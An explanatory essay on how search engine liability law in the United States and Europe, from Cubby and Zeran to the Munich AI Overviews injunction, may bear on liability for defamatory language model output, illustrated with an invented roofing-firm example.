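# Liability for harm caused by language model output: what the history of search engine liability suggests

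## What does it mean to hold a search engine or a language model liable for what it shows?

A search engine lists web pages that match a query. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, writes new text in answer to a question. Both can show a reader a false and damaging statement about a person or a business. The injured party may sue the company that runs the service, often because the original author is anonymous or has no money. Holding the company liable means a court orders it to pay for the harm, to stop showing the statement, or both. Courts began working out the rules for search engines in the late 1990s and are now doing so for language models. Some judges compare the two directly.

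A search company is an intermediary for most of what it shows. It carries, stores, links to or finds material that other people made, which lawyers call third-party content. Much of the dispute about language models is over whether the companies that provide them are also intermediaries for what the models produce.

### What a claimant has to prove

Many of the cases concern defamation. In an invented example, a customer looks up Tarnbrook Roofing, a small company with a clean record, and reads that its owner is a convicted fraudster. The person convicted was the owner of Tarnbrook Roof Repairs, an unrelated business in the next county that took deposits for work it never did.

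*Defamation*, a guide by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, takes its list of the elements of defamation from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a standard summary of American case law. The claimant needs a false and defamatory statement about them, publication to a third party, fault on the publisher's part, and harm, although some statements count as harmful without proof of a particular loss. The statement must also be one of fact. A claim that someone was convicted of a crime is factual because court records can disprove it, whereas "Tarnbrook does ugly work" is an opinion. Finally, the statement must be "of and concerning" the claimant, in the words of the Arizona law text *§ 6.4.4 Introduction*. A sentence that names Tarnbrook Roofing easily meets that test, but one about "a roofer called Tarnbrook" might not.

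In *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, law professor Eugene Volokh explains that defamation law treats a statement as published if even one person other than the victim receives it, and that the law has always covered private letters and telephone calls. On this reading, a chatbot's answer to a single user counts as publication, even if nobody else ever gets the same wording.

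Fault is difficult to establish in claims about automated text. In the United States, a private person or an ordinary business generally has to show negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public official or public figure has to show actual malice, which doesn't require spite but does require that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In the Tarnbrook example, nobody at the search company read the sentence before the customer did. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*, the framework presumes an identifiable human speaker. A court faced with machine-written text must decide whether to treat the system's owner, its developer or the business that deployed it as the publisher before it can look for carelessness.

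### Publishers, distributors and carriers

Long before the web, American courts classified businesses that passed on other people's words by how much control each had. The Volokh Conspiracy's *47 U.S.C. § 230 and the Publisher/Distributor/Platform Distinction* describes the three resulting roles.

A publisher, such as a newspaper, chooses what it prints and has to be careful about it. It is liable for a reader's letter in much the same way as for its own articles, whether or not anyone complained first. A distributor, such as a bookshop or a library, also chooses its stock but isn't expected to vet every book. It becomes liable only if it learns that a particular book contains a likely libel and leaves the book on the shelf. A carrier, such as a telephone company, generally has no right to choose among messages, so it isn't liable for them. In Volokh's example, a phone company isn't liable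 for a libelous answering machine greeting even if it knows about the greeting and does nothing.

Notice-based liability grew out of the bookshop rule. Under it, a company becomes responsible when somebody tells it about unlawful content and it fails to act. This appeals to intermediaries because they need not check millions of items in advance. But a company with little at stake in any one item will often find it safer to remove the item than to investigate, and Volokh warns of this pressure particularly where the demands come from wealthy and litigious people. The rule also assumes that there is a definite item to remove, such as a book or a link. That assumption is shakier for text that a machine composes afresh for each reader.

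Section 230, a US statute of 1996, displaced much of this scheme for third-party content online. Lawyers still rely on the old roles whenever a court has to decide what kind of business a new service resembles.

What the claimant asks for also matters. Damages compensate for harm already done, such as the customers Tarnbrook lost, while an injunction forbids the company to show the statement again. In a real case similar to the invented one, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google in May 2026 over an AI-written search summary. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that the summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams and operating under shifting names. The judgment (LG München I, 2026) is based on a company's right of personality, which serves the purpose in Germany that a defamation claim would serve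 in America. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that Google faces fines of up to €250,000 per violation if it disobeys the order. Such fines do not compensate the publisher for business it has already lost. A ruling that a company must stop showing a statement is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the company must also pay for the harm the statement caused.

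### One mistake in five displays

Tarnbrook's customer might see the false statement in any of five forms: a link, a snippet, an autocomplete suggestion, an AI summary or a free-standing chatbot answer. The company that runs the service contributes least to the link and progressively more to each later form.

In the case of the link, a member of a homeowners' forum has confused the two firms and posted that Tarnbrook Roofing's owner is a convicted fraudster, and the search engine lists the page. The member wrote the harmful words, and either the member or whoever runs the forum can delete them. The search company can only drop the link, which leaves the post up but makes it far harder to find.

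A snippet is the short extract under a link. If it reproduces the forum member's sentence, the forum member is still the author, although the search company's software chose the sentence. But extraction can also create a falsehood. Suppose a trade directory lists both firms, one after the other, and describes each correctly. If a snippet joins the name from one entry to "convicted of fraud" from the next with an ellipsis, it makes a false claim that the directory's editor never made, even though the editor wrote every word. The editor could rearrange the page or add a "nosnippet" instruction, which *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) mentions among the controls available to site owners. The search company could suppress the snippet and keep the link. Tarnbrook can't make any of these changes itself, so it has to ask the editor or the search company.

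With autocomplete, the customer types "Tarnbrook Roofing" and the search box suggests "Tarnbrook Roofing fraud". Google says that its predictions reflect real searches and take into account language, location, trending interest and the user's own past queries. In this case, many people had searched for the phrase, perhaps after hearing about the other firm, but they were not making a claim to anyone. Google's system then showed their searches to a new reader as a suggestion. It is debatable whether three words without a verb amount to a statement of fact. There is no outside page to correct, and although Tarnbrook can report the prediction to Google, only Google can remove it.

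The prose in an AI summary comes from a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to the next word given the words so far. The model learns these probabilities from a large body of text, then writes by repeatedly choosing a word and adding it to the sequence. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches for documents that match the user's query, then gives them to the model with the question and instructs it to answer from them. Google's AI Overviews work in roughly this way. A version of Gemini, coupled to Google's ranking system, writes an answer with links to the pages it draws on.

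Retrieval narrows what the model is likely to write, but the model can still write things the pages don't contain. In Tarnbrook's case, the system might fetch the firm's own website and an accurate newspaper report about Tarnbrook Roof Repairs, and the model might combine them: "Tarnbrook Roofing is a local firm whose owner was convicted of fraud." Computer scientists know this failure well. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, built a test from Wikipedia's lists of different people and things that share a name, and found that the leading models of the time often merged facts about them. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result is better evidence of how the error happens than of how often it happens now.

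Two current measurements of how often cited pages support the claims in Google's AI Overviews disagree. Xu and colleagues extracted 98,020 claims from AI Overviews collected in March and April 2026 and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. For 4.1% of claims, the sources contradicted the claim or conflicted with each other about it, and for 7.0% the retrievable text did not address it. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of cited statements. In one example, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of its sources had recommended.

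Much of the gap probably comes from the different questions the studies used. About two-thirds of the searches in the first study concerned sport and entertainment, while the second used long medical queries. The teams also used different automated checkers. Neither figure measures how often statements are false, let alone libelous. Agnoli and colleagues found that an overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its sources supported it, so an unsupported sentence may well be true. Still, both studies found that summaries with citations often contain statements that the cited sources do not support. Agnoli and colleagues cite an estimate that 2.5 billion people a month use the search engine that shows these summaries.

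The claim about Tarnbrook's owner appears only in the summary. The newspaper correctly reported a different man's conviction, and Tarnbrook's website described roofs. The newspaper has nothing to retract, and if it hid its report from Google, it would be withdrawing a true story because of someone else's mistake. Only the company that generated the summary can remove the claim.

The remaining case is the free-standing chatbot answer, which the model produces without retrieving any page. The same product may search the web for one question and answer the next from the model alone, so the distinction applies to answers more than to products. Without retrieval, the model has only the patterns left by its training, and it can produce a hallucination, a false statement that its sources do not support. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an openly available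 model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

Their explanation begins with the difference between spelling, which follows patterns that a model can learn, and birthdays, which follow none. Criminal records follow none either. Kalai and colleagues show that training on such facts produces errors even if the training text contains no mistakes. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Further training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance. But most of the tests that developers use to compare models award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores higher on average than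 admitting ignorance. Retrieval reduces the problem, they note, but the incentive to guess remains whenever the search finds nothing conclusive. Both the training text and the search results are likely to contain little about a six-person roofing firm.

If a chatbot tells a customer that the owner of a firm called Tarnbrook went to prison, there may be no human-written source for the claim. There may also be no stored sentence to delete, because the model composes each answer anew and the next user may get different words. Apart from the user, who can choose not to believe the claim, only the company that runs the chatbot can do anything about it, by blocking the firm's name, filtering the output or retraining the model.

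### The claim that courts will need another decade

Companies that offer language models typically assign responsibility for the output to the user in their terms of service, as Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, a survey of what might follow if models replace search. If a model systematically defamed a public figure, the users who had asked it questions would then be liable. Sadeddine and colleagues call this result absurd and conclude that the provider has to bear some of the responsibility.

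They write that courts took "over a decade" to settle the liability of search engines, and that "a similarly long process" is to be expected for language models. This is a natural expectation, but they offer no timeline to support it. They don't identify a first case, a date by which they consider the search rules settled, or the country whose courts they mean, and each of those choices could change the estimate a good deal.

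Sadeddine and colleagues also use the search cases to predict what the future rules will be. They cite a 2013 judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on Google's autocomplete, and a case in which a company was held responsible for what its website's chatbot wrote, as signs that judges will look to what users can reasonably expect. The comparison with search thus suggests both how long courts will take to settle the law on language models and what rules they will adopt, but one prediction could be right and the other wrong. Courts might adopt the search rules in full within three or four years, or take fifteen years and arrive at quite different rules.

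## How did United States law come to protect search engines?

The American rules on search engines grew out of two lawsuits about online subscription services. In the early 1990s many people went online through companies such as CompuServe, Prodigy and America Online (AOL), which carried newsletters and ran discussion boards for their customers. When a libel appeared on one of these services, a court had to decide whether the service was more like a newspaper or a bookshop.

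In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal trial court in New York treated an online service like a bookshop. CompuServe carried Rumorville, a daily newsletter about the media business that an outside firm wrote and uploaded. A competitor sued for libel over Rumorville's statements about it. CompuServe had no opportunity to review an issue before subscribers could read it, and the judge compared the service to an electronic library. The claim failed because the plaintiffs couldn't show that CompuServe knew or had reason to know about the statements.

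A New York state court reached the opposite result four years later in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. An unidentified user of a Prodigy bulletin board had accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. (The firm's president later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.) Prodigy, too, asked the court to apply the bookshop rule. The court refused because Prodigy advertised its control over content and actively screened and edited the messages on its boards, according to federal appeals judge J. Harvie Wilkinson's summary in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). The court therefore treated Prodigy as a publisher, which made it liable for the user's post.

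The two decisions penalized moderation. CompuServe had reviewed nothing and escaped liability, while Prodigy, which had tried to keep offensive posts off its boards, was held responsible for the ones it missed. A cautious lawyer would have told any online service to stop reviewing posts. Both decisions came from trial courts and did not bind judges elsewhere, so higher courts might eventually have resolved the problem, but Congress acted first. The House of Representatives adopted the first version of what became Section 230 on August 4, 1995, less than three months after the Prodigy judgment, and the statute took effect in February 1996.

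### The statute and the rejection of notice

Section 230 appears in the U.S. Code as *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Subsection (c)(2) addresses the Prodigy problem by protecting a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. But search companies mostly rely on subsection (c)(1), which forbids courts to treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that comes from "another information content provider".

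Subsection (f)(3) defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information online. The words "in part" mean that a statement can have more than one provider. If a search company helps to develop a sentence that somebody else began, it becomes a provider of that sentence too and loses the protection of (c)(1) for it, even if it is only an intermediary for the rest of the page. *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service (Brannon and Holmes, 2021), similarly explains that a service isn't liable for what third parties supply, but can be liable for information it has developed itself and for activities unrelated to third-party content.

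The definitions also cover software that can "cache, search, subset, organize, reorganize, or translate content", so search companies have had little trouble showing that they run the kind of service the statute protects. But the statute has no rule about complaints, so it was unclear at first whether a company could ignore a libel after the victim reported it.

Kenneth Zeran's case settled that question for most purposes. On April 25, 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on an AOL board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at Zeran's home number in Seattle. Zeran had nothing to do with the shirts. He couldn't change the number because he used it for his business. He called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post, but similar ones kept appearing. By April 30 he was getting an abusive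 call about every two minutes. He sued AOL rather than the hoaxer, who he said was impossible to identify because AOL kept poor records.

Zeran argued that Section 230 mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, so AOL, which had received notice, should have been liable under the bookshop rule. Wilkinson, writing for the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. He reasoned that in defamation law, everyone who takes part in spreading a statement publishes it. A distributor is therefore a type of publisher held to a more lenient standard, and a statute that rules out publisher liability also rules out distributor liability. He also found that Zeran's calls did not change AOL's role, because a service that receives a complaint has to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, and those are a publisher's decisions.

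Wilkinson also expected, like Volokh, that companies facing notice-based liability would find it safer to remove posts than to investigate complaints. AOL had millions of subscribers, and each complaint would require an investigation, a legal judgment and a quick decision. Complaining was also free, so people could use complaints against speech they disliked. A service that screened its own boards would find more doubtful posts, and that knowledge would expose it to liability. Notice-based liability would therefore restore the incentive against screening that Congress had just tried to remove.

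FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critique of the decision, argues that Wilkinson went well beyond the statute and its history when he found a broad free-speech purpose in a provision meant to encourage screening. This criticism is only partly fair, because Congress wrote findings about political discourse into the section, along with a policy of keeping the online market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". The objection to Wilkinson's reading of "publisher" is harder to answer, because the Prodigy case, to which Congress was reacting, had depended on the difference between a publisher and a distributor. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned the reading on similar grounds in 2020, but courts have kept to it. The result is harsh for someone in Zeran's position, because AOL's knowledge of the hoax made no difference to its liability.

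### The first search case

Courts now usually treat (c)(1) as a three-part test. In *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019), Chief Judge Merrick Garland stated the version that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. uses. The defendant must be a provider or user of an interactive computer service, the information must come from another information content provider, and the claim must seek to hold the defendant liable as the publisher or speaker of that information. If all three requirements are met, the court must dismiss the claim. In the search cases, the parties have mostly argued about the second requirement, whether the information came from someone else.

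An early example is *Parker v. Google, Inc* (2006), brought by Gordon Roy Parker, a writer who represented himself. Judge Surrick addressed each claim in Parker's 72-page complaint, which named Google and 50,000 unknown defendants. Google had archived hostile posts about Parker from USENET, a worldwide system of discussion boards, and had stored a copy of a website that attacked him. Parker said it continued to do so after he complained. He also claimed that the search results for his name amounted to an unauthorized biography.

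The biography claim is the interesting one because Google had compiled the list itself. Its software had picked the pages, extracted passages and put them in order, but Surrick still treated the material as third-party content. Other people had written the words that hurt Parker, and each of his claims depended on what those people had done. Complaining to Google didn't help Parker, for the same reason that complaining to AOL hadn't helped Zeran.

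In *Parker v. Google, Inc* (2007), the Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal but marked its opinion as not precedential, so later courts need not follow it. In *Third Circuit Bounces Lawsuit Over Google Groups*, the law professor Eric Goldman (2007) called the opinion "unhelpfully conclusory", though he thought it showed that at least some appeals courts would give search engines a lot of leeway. That seems right, since Parker is good evidence of judges' instincts about search but offers little guidance on how much a search engine could add before it became a content provider itself.

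### Neutral tools and material contribution

The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and most of the western states, set out a test in *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). The website matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. To register, users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, and they chose from menus what they would accept in a roommate. The site used the answers to decide which listings each user could see. Two fair-housing groups argued that this broke housing discrimination laws.

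The users had supplied the answers, but the court held that the company had helped to develop them. It wrote the questions, required people to answer them to use the site, and offered only a fixed set of replies. It had therefore contributed materially to whatever made the content unlawful. The same profile page had an empty box for additional comments, where some users stated discriminatory preferences in their own words. Section 230 protected the company when it published those comments as written, because the box was a neutral tool that people could use for lawful or unlawful purposes without any encouragement from the site.

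Judge Alex Kozinski, who wrote the opinion, used an ordinary search engine as a contrast. Someone who searches for "white roommate" may be planning to discriminate, but the search engine has contributed nothing to the illegality. Kozinski also applied the test to editing. A website can correct a user's spelling or trim a post for length and keep its protection. But if it deletes the word "not" from a message that a named person "did not steal the artwork", it has made an innocent message libelous and is responsible for the libel.

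On this approach, the amount a company adds matters less than whether the addition is what makes the content unlawful. Roommates.com added a great deal of structure, most of it harmless, and lost its protection only for the parts that allegedly produced discrimination. (It won in the end. In 2012 the Ninth Circuit held that the housing laws don't reach a person's choice of roommate.)

### A snippet and a map pin

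Colin O'Kroley searched Google for his own name and found a snippet that read "indecency with a child in Trial Court Cause N", followed by an ellipsis and the name of a case he had brought, *O'Kroley v. Pringle*. He had never been involved in a case about indecency with a child. The snippet came from the Texas Advance Sheet, a digest of Texas court opinions, which listed his case immediately after a case about that crime. A reader who clicked the link would have seen that the two entries were unrelated. O'Kroley sued Google and others for $19.2 trillion.

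*Want To Scrub Google Search Results In The US*, a post on Goldman's blog, quotes O'Kroley's main argument that the digest was harmless when read in full and that Google's algorithm had created the libel by putting two fragments side by side. This argument is much better than one would expect from the damages he sought, because no person had linked him to the crime.

Judge Sutton rejected this claim for the Sixth Circuit in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc* (2016). Google had removed spaces, changed the font and kept the snippet up after O'Kroley complained, but Sutton regarded these as the traditional work of a publisher, which Section 230 protects. Citing earlier cases including Roommates.com, he added that an ordinary search engine does not "develop" the content it displays. He then applied the material contribution test to the ellipsis. If Google had inserted it, Google might have been responsible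 for linking O'Kroley to the crime, but Google had only reproduced it from the digest's own preview of the case.

That last point makes the decision narrower than it looks. O'Kroley doesn't settle the case of the Tarnbrook snippet, in which the search engine itself joins two directory entries with an ellipsis. The search company would argue that ordinary search engines choose and join extracts. Tarnbrook would answer that the join alone creates the libel, much as the missing "not" does in Kozinski's example. But Kozinski was describing an editor who changes the meaning on purpose, and an algorithm that cuts text at a fixed length has no such purpose.

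Marshall's Locksmith concerned information that search engines had converted into another form. Fourteen locksmith companies sued Google, Microsoft and Yahoo. People who are locked out usually call the closest locksmith, so dishonest firms set up hundreds or thousands of websites with local telephone numbers and either fictitious addresses or no address. The search engines turned these details into pins on a map. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies knew the listings were false and published them anyway, so that honest locksmiths would have to buy advertisements to be seen.

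Garland began with false street addresses. When a search engine uses a dot on a map to show the position a phone has sent, that position is still the user's information. The same is true of a locksmith's stated address shown as a pin. Every display of someone else's information requires converting a digital signal into words or pictures, so if conversion alone removed the protection, no such display would be protected.

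The harder claim was about vague addresses. A scam firm might say only that it served the Washington area and give a number with the local 202 area code. According to the plaintiffs, the search engine would then place a pin at an arbitrary spot within that area. No scammer had named that spot, so the search engine had added a specific false detail. Garland nevertheless found that the pin was third-party content, because the firm's own claims limited where it could go, even if they didn't fix it exactly, and because the algorithm was neutral, treating honest and dishonest locksmiths alike. The plaintiffs had weakened their own case on this point by alleging that the scammers had "tricked Google". They had also alleged that the companies altered results by hand to increase profits. That would have been a different matter, but they forfeited the point by not arguing it on appeal.

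The arbitrary pin is about as far as courts have extended Section 230 in a search case, and Garland limited the ruling. He wrote in a footnote that the court was not protecting all information that a company derives from third-party information. At the hearing, the search companies' lawyer had suggested that they would be immune even if they invented locksmiths' addresses. Garland called the suggestion "remarkable" and rejected it, because an invented address does not come from a third party. The court did not decide cases that fall between a loosely derived pin and an invented address, and much of the argument over language models is about where their text falls between the two.

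### Copyright took another path

A photographer whose pictures turn up in search results has very different rights from a libeled roofer, because subsection (e)(2) of Section 230 leaves intellectual property law untouched. In the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, Congress adopted for copyright the kind of notice rule that Wilkinson had rejected for defamation a year earlier.

Section 512(d) of that act is a safe harbour for "information location tools", such as directories, indexes and links. A search company that links to infringing material owes no damages if it meets certain conditions. It must not know about the infringement, or be aware of facts that make it apparent. It must not profit directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. And once it learns of the infringement or receives a proper notice, it must act quickly to remove the link. The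 notice has to identify the copyrighted work and the link, and a sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for the harm. These requirements partly address Wilkinson's worry about complaints that take no effort and carry no risk for the sender, although search companies still have an incentive to remove links before checking whether the complaint is valid.

Parker's lawsuit involved both systems. Section 230 barred his negligence claim even though he had told Google about the website that attacked him, because notice made no difference under that law. One of his copyright claims, for contributing to other people's infringement, failed partly because his letters to Google hadn't identified any particular registered work. He might have got further with that claim if they had.

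A company outside the safe harbour can still win under ordinary copyright law, and the two leading image-search cases were decided mostly under that law. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), a photographer sued a search engine that showed thumbnails of the pictures on his websites. Arriba's software had made the thumbnails, so the company couldn't attribute the copying to anyone else. The Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were fair use, which is copying that the law permits without a licence. They helped people find pictures, a different purpose from the originals' artistic one, and were too small and coarse to replace the originals. The court left open whether Arriba had infringed by showing the full-size pictures inside its own pages.

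*Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) took up that question in a dispute with Google. Perfect 10 sold photographs of nude models, which other websites had copied without permission, and Google's image search displayed thumbnails of the copies. Perfect 10 also sold small images for mobile phones, so its claim that thumbnails could hurt its sales was stronger than Kelly's. The Ninth Circuit again found that the thumbnails were fair use. It also found that Google hadn't displayed copies of the full-size images, because they weren't stored on Google's computers. Google sent the user's browser an address, and the browser fetched the photograph from the infringing website. But the court said Google could be liable for contributing to infringement if it knew that specific infringing images were available through its search engine, could take simple measures to prevent further damage and failed to take them.

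United States law therefore has no single rule for search engines. A search company is not liable if it ignores a complaint about a link to libelous material, but it may owe damages if the complaint is about a link to material that infringes copyright. Anyone who predicts that United States law will treat language models like search engines has to specify whether they mean the defamation rule or the copyright rule.

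### The Supreme Court passes, and the Ninth Circuit narrows the protection

The Supreme Court first agreed to interpret Section 230 in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023). The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student whom Islamic State attackers killed in Paris in 2015, argued that YouTube had recommended the group's videos to users. The question was whether Section 230 covers a service's own recommendations of third-party content. A broad answer could have affected search rankings too, and one justice raised AI-written text at the hearing. In a companion case about Twitter, decided the same day, the court held that very similar allegations didn't amount to aiding terrorism. Since the Gonzalez complaint appeared to state little or no valid claim, the court declined to decide whether Section 230 would have blocked it.

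Lower courts were left to disagree. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations to a child were the company's own expressive activity and fell outside Section 230. That is hard to reconcile with the idea, central to *Marshall's Locksmith*, that third-party content remains third-party content when a neutral algorithm processes it. However, a feed that picks videos for someone who hasn't searched for anything differs from a search result.

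The most recent change concerns when a company can use Section 230's protection. Thousands of lawsuits accuse Meta and other companies of designing social media to be addictive to young people. The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026) puts the number at 2,400, while Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) puts it above 3,000. Meta asked the trial judge to dismiss many of the claims under Section 230. The judge dismissed some and let others go ahead, and Meta appealed at once.

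American defendants normally have to wait for a final judgment before they appeal. They can appeal earlier if a court denies them immunity from suit, because a right not to stand trial would be worthless if it were recognized only after the trial. On August 10, 2026, in the Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Jacqueline Nguyen held that Section 230 provides a defence to liability, not immunity from suit. An appeals court can still apply that defence after a trial, so Meta's appeal was premature.

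The difference between winning on a motion to dismiss and winning later is largely cost. A motion to dismiss challenges the complaint, and lawyers can argue it on paper in a few months. If it fails, the case moves to discovery, in which each side demands the other's internal documents and questions its employees under oath, and then possibly to trial. In the United States each side generally pays its own lawyers, so a defendant who finally wins on appeal doesn't get that money back.

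Meta's best textual argument relied on subsection (e)(3), which says that "no cause of action may be brought" and no liability imposed under inconsistent state laws. Meta argued that the words about bringing a cause of action would add nothing if the statute protected companies only from liability. Nguyen offered two explanations for them. They might cover lawsuits for an injunction, in case a court read "liability" to mean only damages, or Congress might have repeated itself to be safe. The drafters had added the sentence in (e)(3) to the bill late, among what they called "minor modifications", which would be an odd way to introduce a rare right to avoid trial.

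She also pointed out that Congress has expressly granted such a right elsewhere, as in an antitrust exemption for charitable annuities that spares defendants the burden of discovery and trial. Immunity from suit otherwise belongs mostly to government officials. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have decided the question, had reached the same conclusion in 2016. Ninth Circuit judges had sometimes called Section 230 an immunity from suit, but Nguyen considered this loose wording in cases where nobody had asked when a company could appeal.

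Critics think the court gave up the most useful part of the statute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues that Meta can afford years of litigation but a community message board can't, and that small services will delete lawful speech to avoid the risk. It faults Nguyen for not discussing a passage in Roommates.com in which the full court wrote that Section 230 must protect websites from "costly and protracted legal battles" as well as from liability. Techdirt's Mike Masnick cites Kozinski's warning in the same opinion about "death by ten thousand duck-bites". On the other side, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which filed a brief in the case, notes that letting parties appeal every ruling immediately would also make lawsuits longer and more expensive, which is the usual reason for making defendants wait.

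Masnick's title exaggerates, I think it is fair to say of any headline that has the court removing "the part that actually mattered".

Trial judges can still dismiss a case on the complaint alone, as they did in Parker, O'Kroley and Marshall's Locksmith, and Nguyen's ruling would not have changed those results. No appeals court had squarely recognized a right to immediate appeal before August 2026. The ruling matters when a trial judge refuses to dismiss. Unless that judge gives the company permission to appeal early, which the judge in Meta's case had already denied once, the company must go through discovery and perhaps a trial. A defendant with a strong and familiar claim to Section 230 will rarely face this, but one whose service is new and whose claim no appeals court has tested is more likely to, and so has more reason to settle.

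## When did courts outside the United States make search engines answer for the pages they list?

Kenneth Zeran and Gordon Parker each complained to the company concerned, but their complaints made no difference under United States law. In most other countries, liability depended on such complaints. Courts there had no equivalent of Section 230, so they applied the common law of publication in England and Australia, general rules on fault and interference in Argentina and Germany, and, from 2014, European data protection law. Nearly all agreed that a search company need not check pages before listing them. They disagreed about what it must do after someone complains, especially when it is not obvious whether the complaint is right.

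### The safe harbours that left out search

The European Union adopted its E-Commerce Directive in June 2000, partly so that online intermediaries would face similar rules in every member state. It created three safe harbours, one for companies that merely carry data, one for temporary copies that speed up delivery (caching), and one for hosts, which store material for their customers. A host loses its protection if it learns of unlawful material and doesn't act quickly to remove it. The directive also forbids member states to impose a general duty to monitor on any of these companies.

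A search engine fits none of the three well. It keeps copies of pages in an index, but the pages' owners never asked it to. The directive did not expressly cover search engines, and the European Commission encouraged governments to fill the gap themselves.

In *Metropolitan International Schools Limited v Designtechnica Corporation*, Mr Justice Eady (2009) of the High Court in London listed how several European governments had protected search engines. Austria and Bulgaria treated them like carriers. Spain and Portugal treated them like hosts, but under Spanish law a search engine counted as knowing that a page was unlawful only after a competent body had declared it so. Hungary protected search engines even if they knew about the statement at issue. Romania protected them until they knew about it, and after that only if they acted rapidly. A complaint letter from an ordinary citizen could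 therefore have legal force in Romania but not in Spain. The United Kingdom had added no such protection, apparently because no case had suggested that search engines needed it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted the hosting rule in *Google France* (2010), a trade mark dispute. Google let advertisers choose keywords, and their adverts appeared when somebody searched for those words. Sellers of imitation Louis Vuitton goods could combine Vuitton's trade marks with words such as "imitation" and "copy". The court held that Google could claim a host's protection for the stored adverts and keywords only if its conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive", meaning that it had not played an "active role" that gave it knowledge of the data or control over them.

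The court held that Google did not play an active role merely by charging for the service, setting the terms of payment or matching a keyword to a search. Its part in drafting the advertising message or choosing the keywords was relevant, and the court left the French judges to determine what that part had been.

The active role test resembles the American test of material contribution, since both depend on what the company did to the content, but the European test focuses on knowledge and control. European protection is also weaker, because a passive host is safe only until it learns of the problem. *Google France* concerned adverts, which advertisers give Google to store. Website owners don't give Google their ordinary pages in that way, so the judgment did not settle whether unpaid search results count as hosting.

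The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which has applied in full since February 2024, didn't settle the question either. It kept the three safe harbours and the ban on general monitoring. It defines an online search engine as an intermediary service but doesn't assign it to any of the three harbours, so courts still have to decide case by case. The act also requires search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Google Search and Bing, to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society at large. That requirement gives courts little help in deciding when a particular link to a libel becomes unlawful.

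### England: no publisher without a person

The claimant in Eady's case sold distance-learning courses, including a game design course called Train2Game. Users of an American technology forum called it a scam. For about three weeks, the third and fourth results of a Google search for "Train2Game" included the words "Train2Game new SCAM for Scheidegger" (Scheidegger was a former trading name of the company). The company sued the forum's owner over the posts and Google over the snippet. It won by default against the owner, an Oregon corporation, but Eady accepted that American courts might well not enforce that judgment. To bring Google before an English court as well, the company had to show a reasonable prospect of winning.

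Eady found that Google had not published the snippet. He wrote that a publisher at common law must have "knowing involvement in the process of publication". Editors meet that requirement even if they don't read every line, because they accept general responsibility for what they print, but someone who plays a purely passive part does not. Nobody at Google had taken part in the search, and the user had chosen the search terms, so Eady called Google a facilitator.

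Eady tested this against a library catalogue. A compiler who merely lists a book is hardly responsible for its contents, but may be liable if the entry repeats the book's allegation that a living politician is corrupt. A snippet looks much more like the second kind of entry. Eady distinguished it only on the ground that a human compiler will at some point have chosen the words, whereas web-crawling "robots" had chosen Google's. His conclusion therefore depended heavily on automation, and a judge who thought that a company intends whatever it builds its software to do could easily reach the opposite result, as an Australian judge did three years later.

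Being told about the posts did not make Google liable. An earlier English case, *Godfrey v Demon Internet*, had made an internet provider liable for a libelous post that it left on its servers after receiving a fax about it. Eady thought a search engine was different because it could not easily ensure that the words would never reappear in its results. Google had blocked the addresses that the claimant identified, but only on google.co.uk, and the forum could move the posts to new addresses. Blocking by keyword would have hidden unrelated pages. When Google's solicitor searched for "train", "game" and "scam" together, only one of the first ten results concerned the claimant. The others included news stories about text-message scams and a train quota scam.

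This is the closest that any court outside the United States came to the result in Zeran's case, but the two aren't quite the same. Eady gave weight to Google's efforts to block the pages, which meant that no one could say it had approved of them or acquiesced. A search company that refused to act would have a weaker case, although it could still rely on his point about future searches. Eady also doubted that Google would qualify for the statutory defence for secondary distributors if a higher court decided that it was a publisher.

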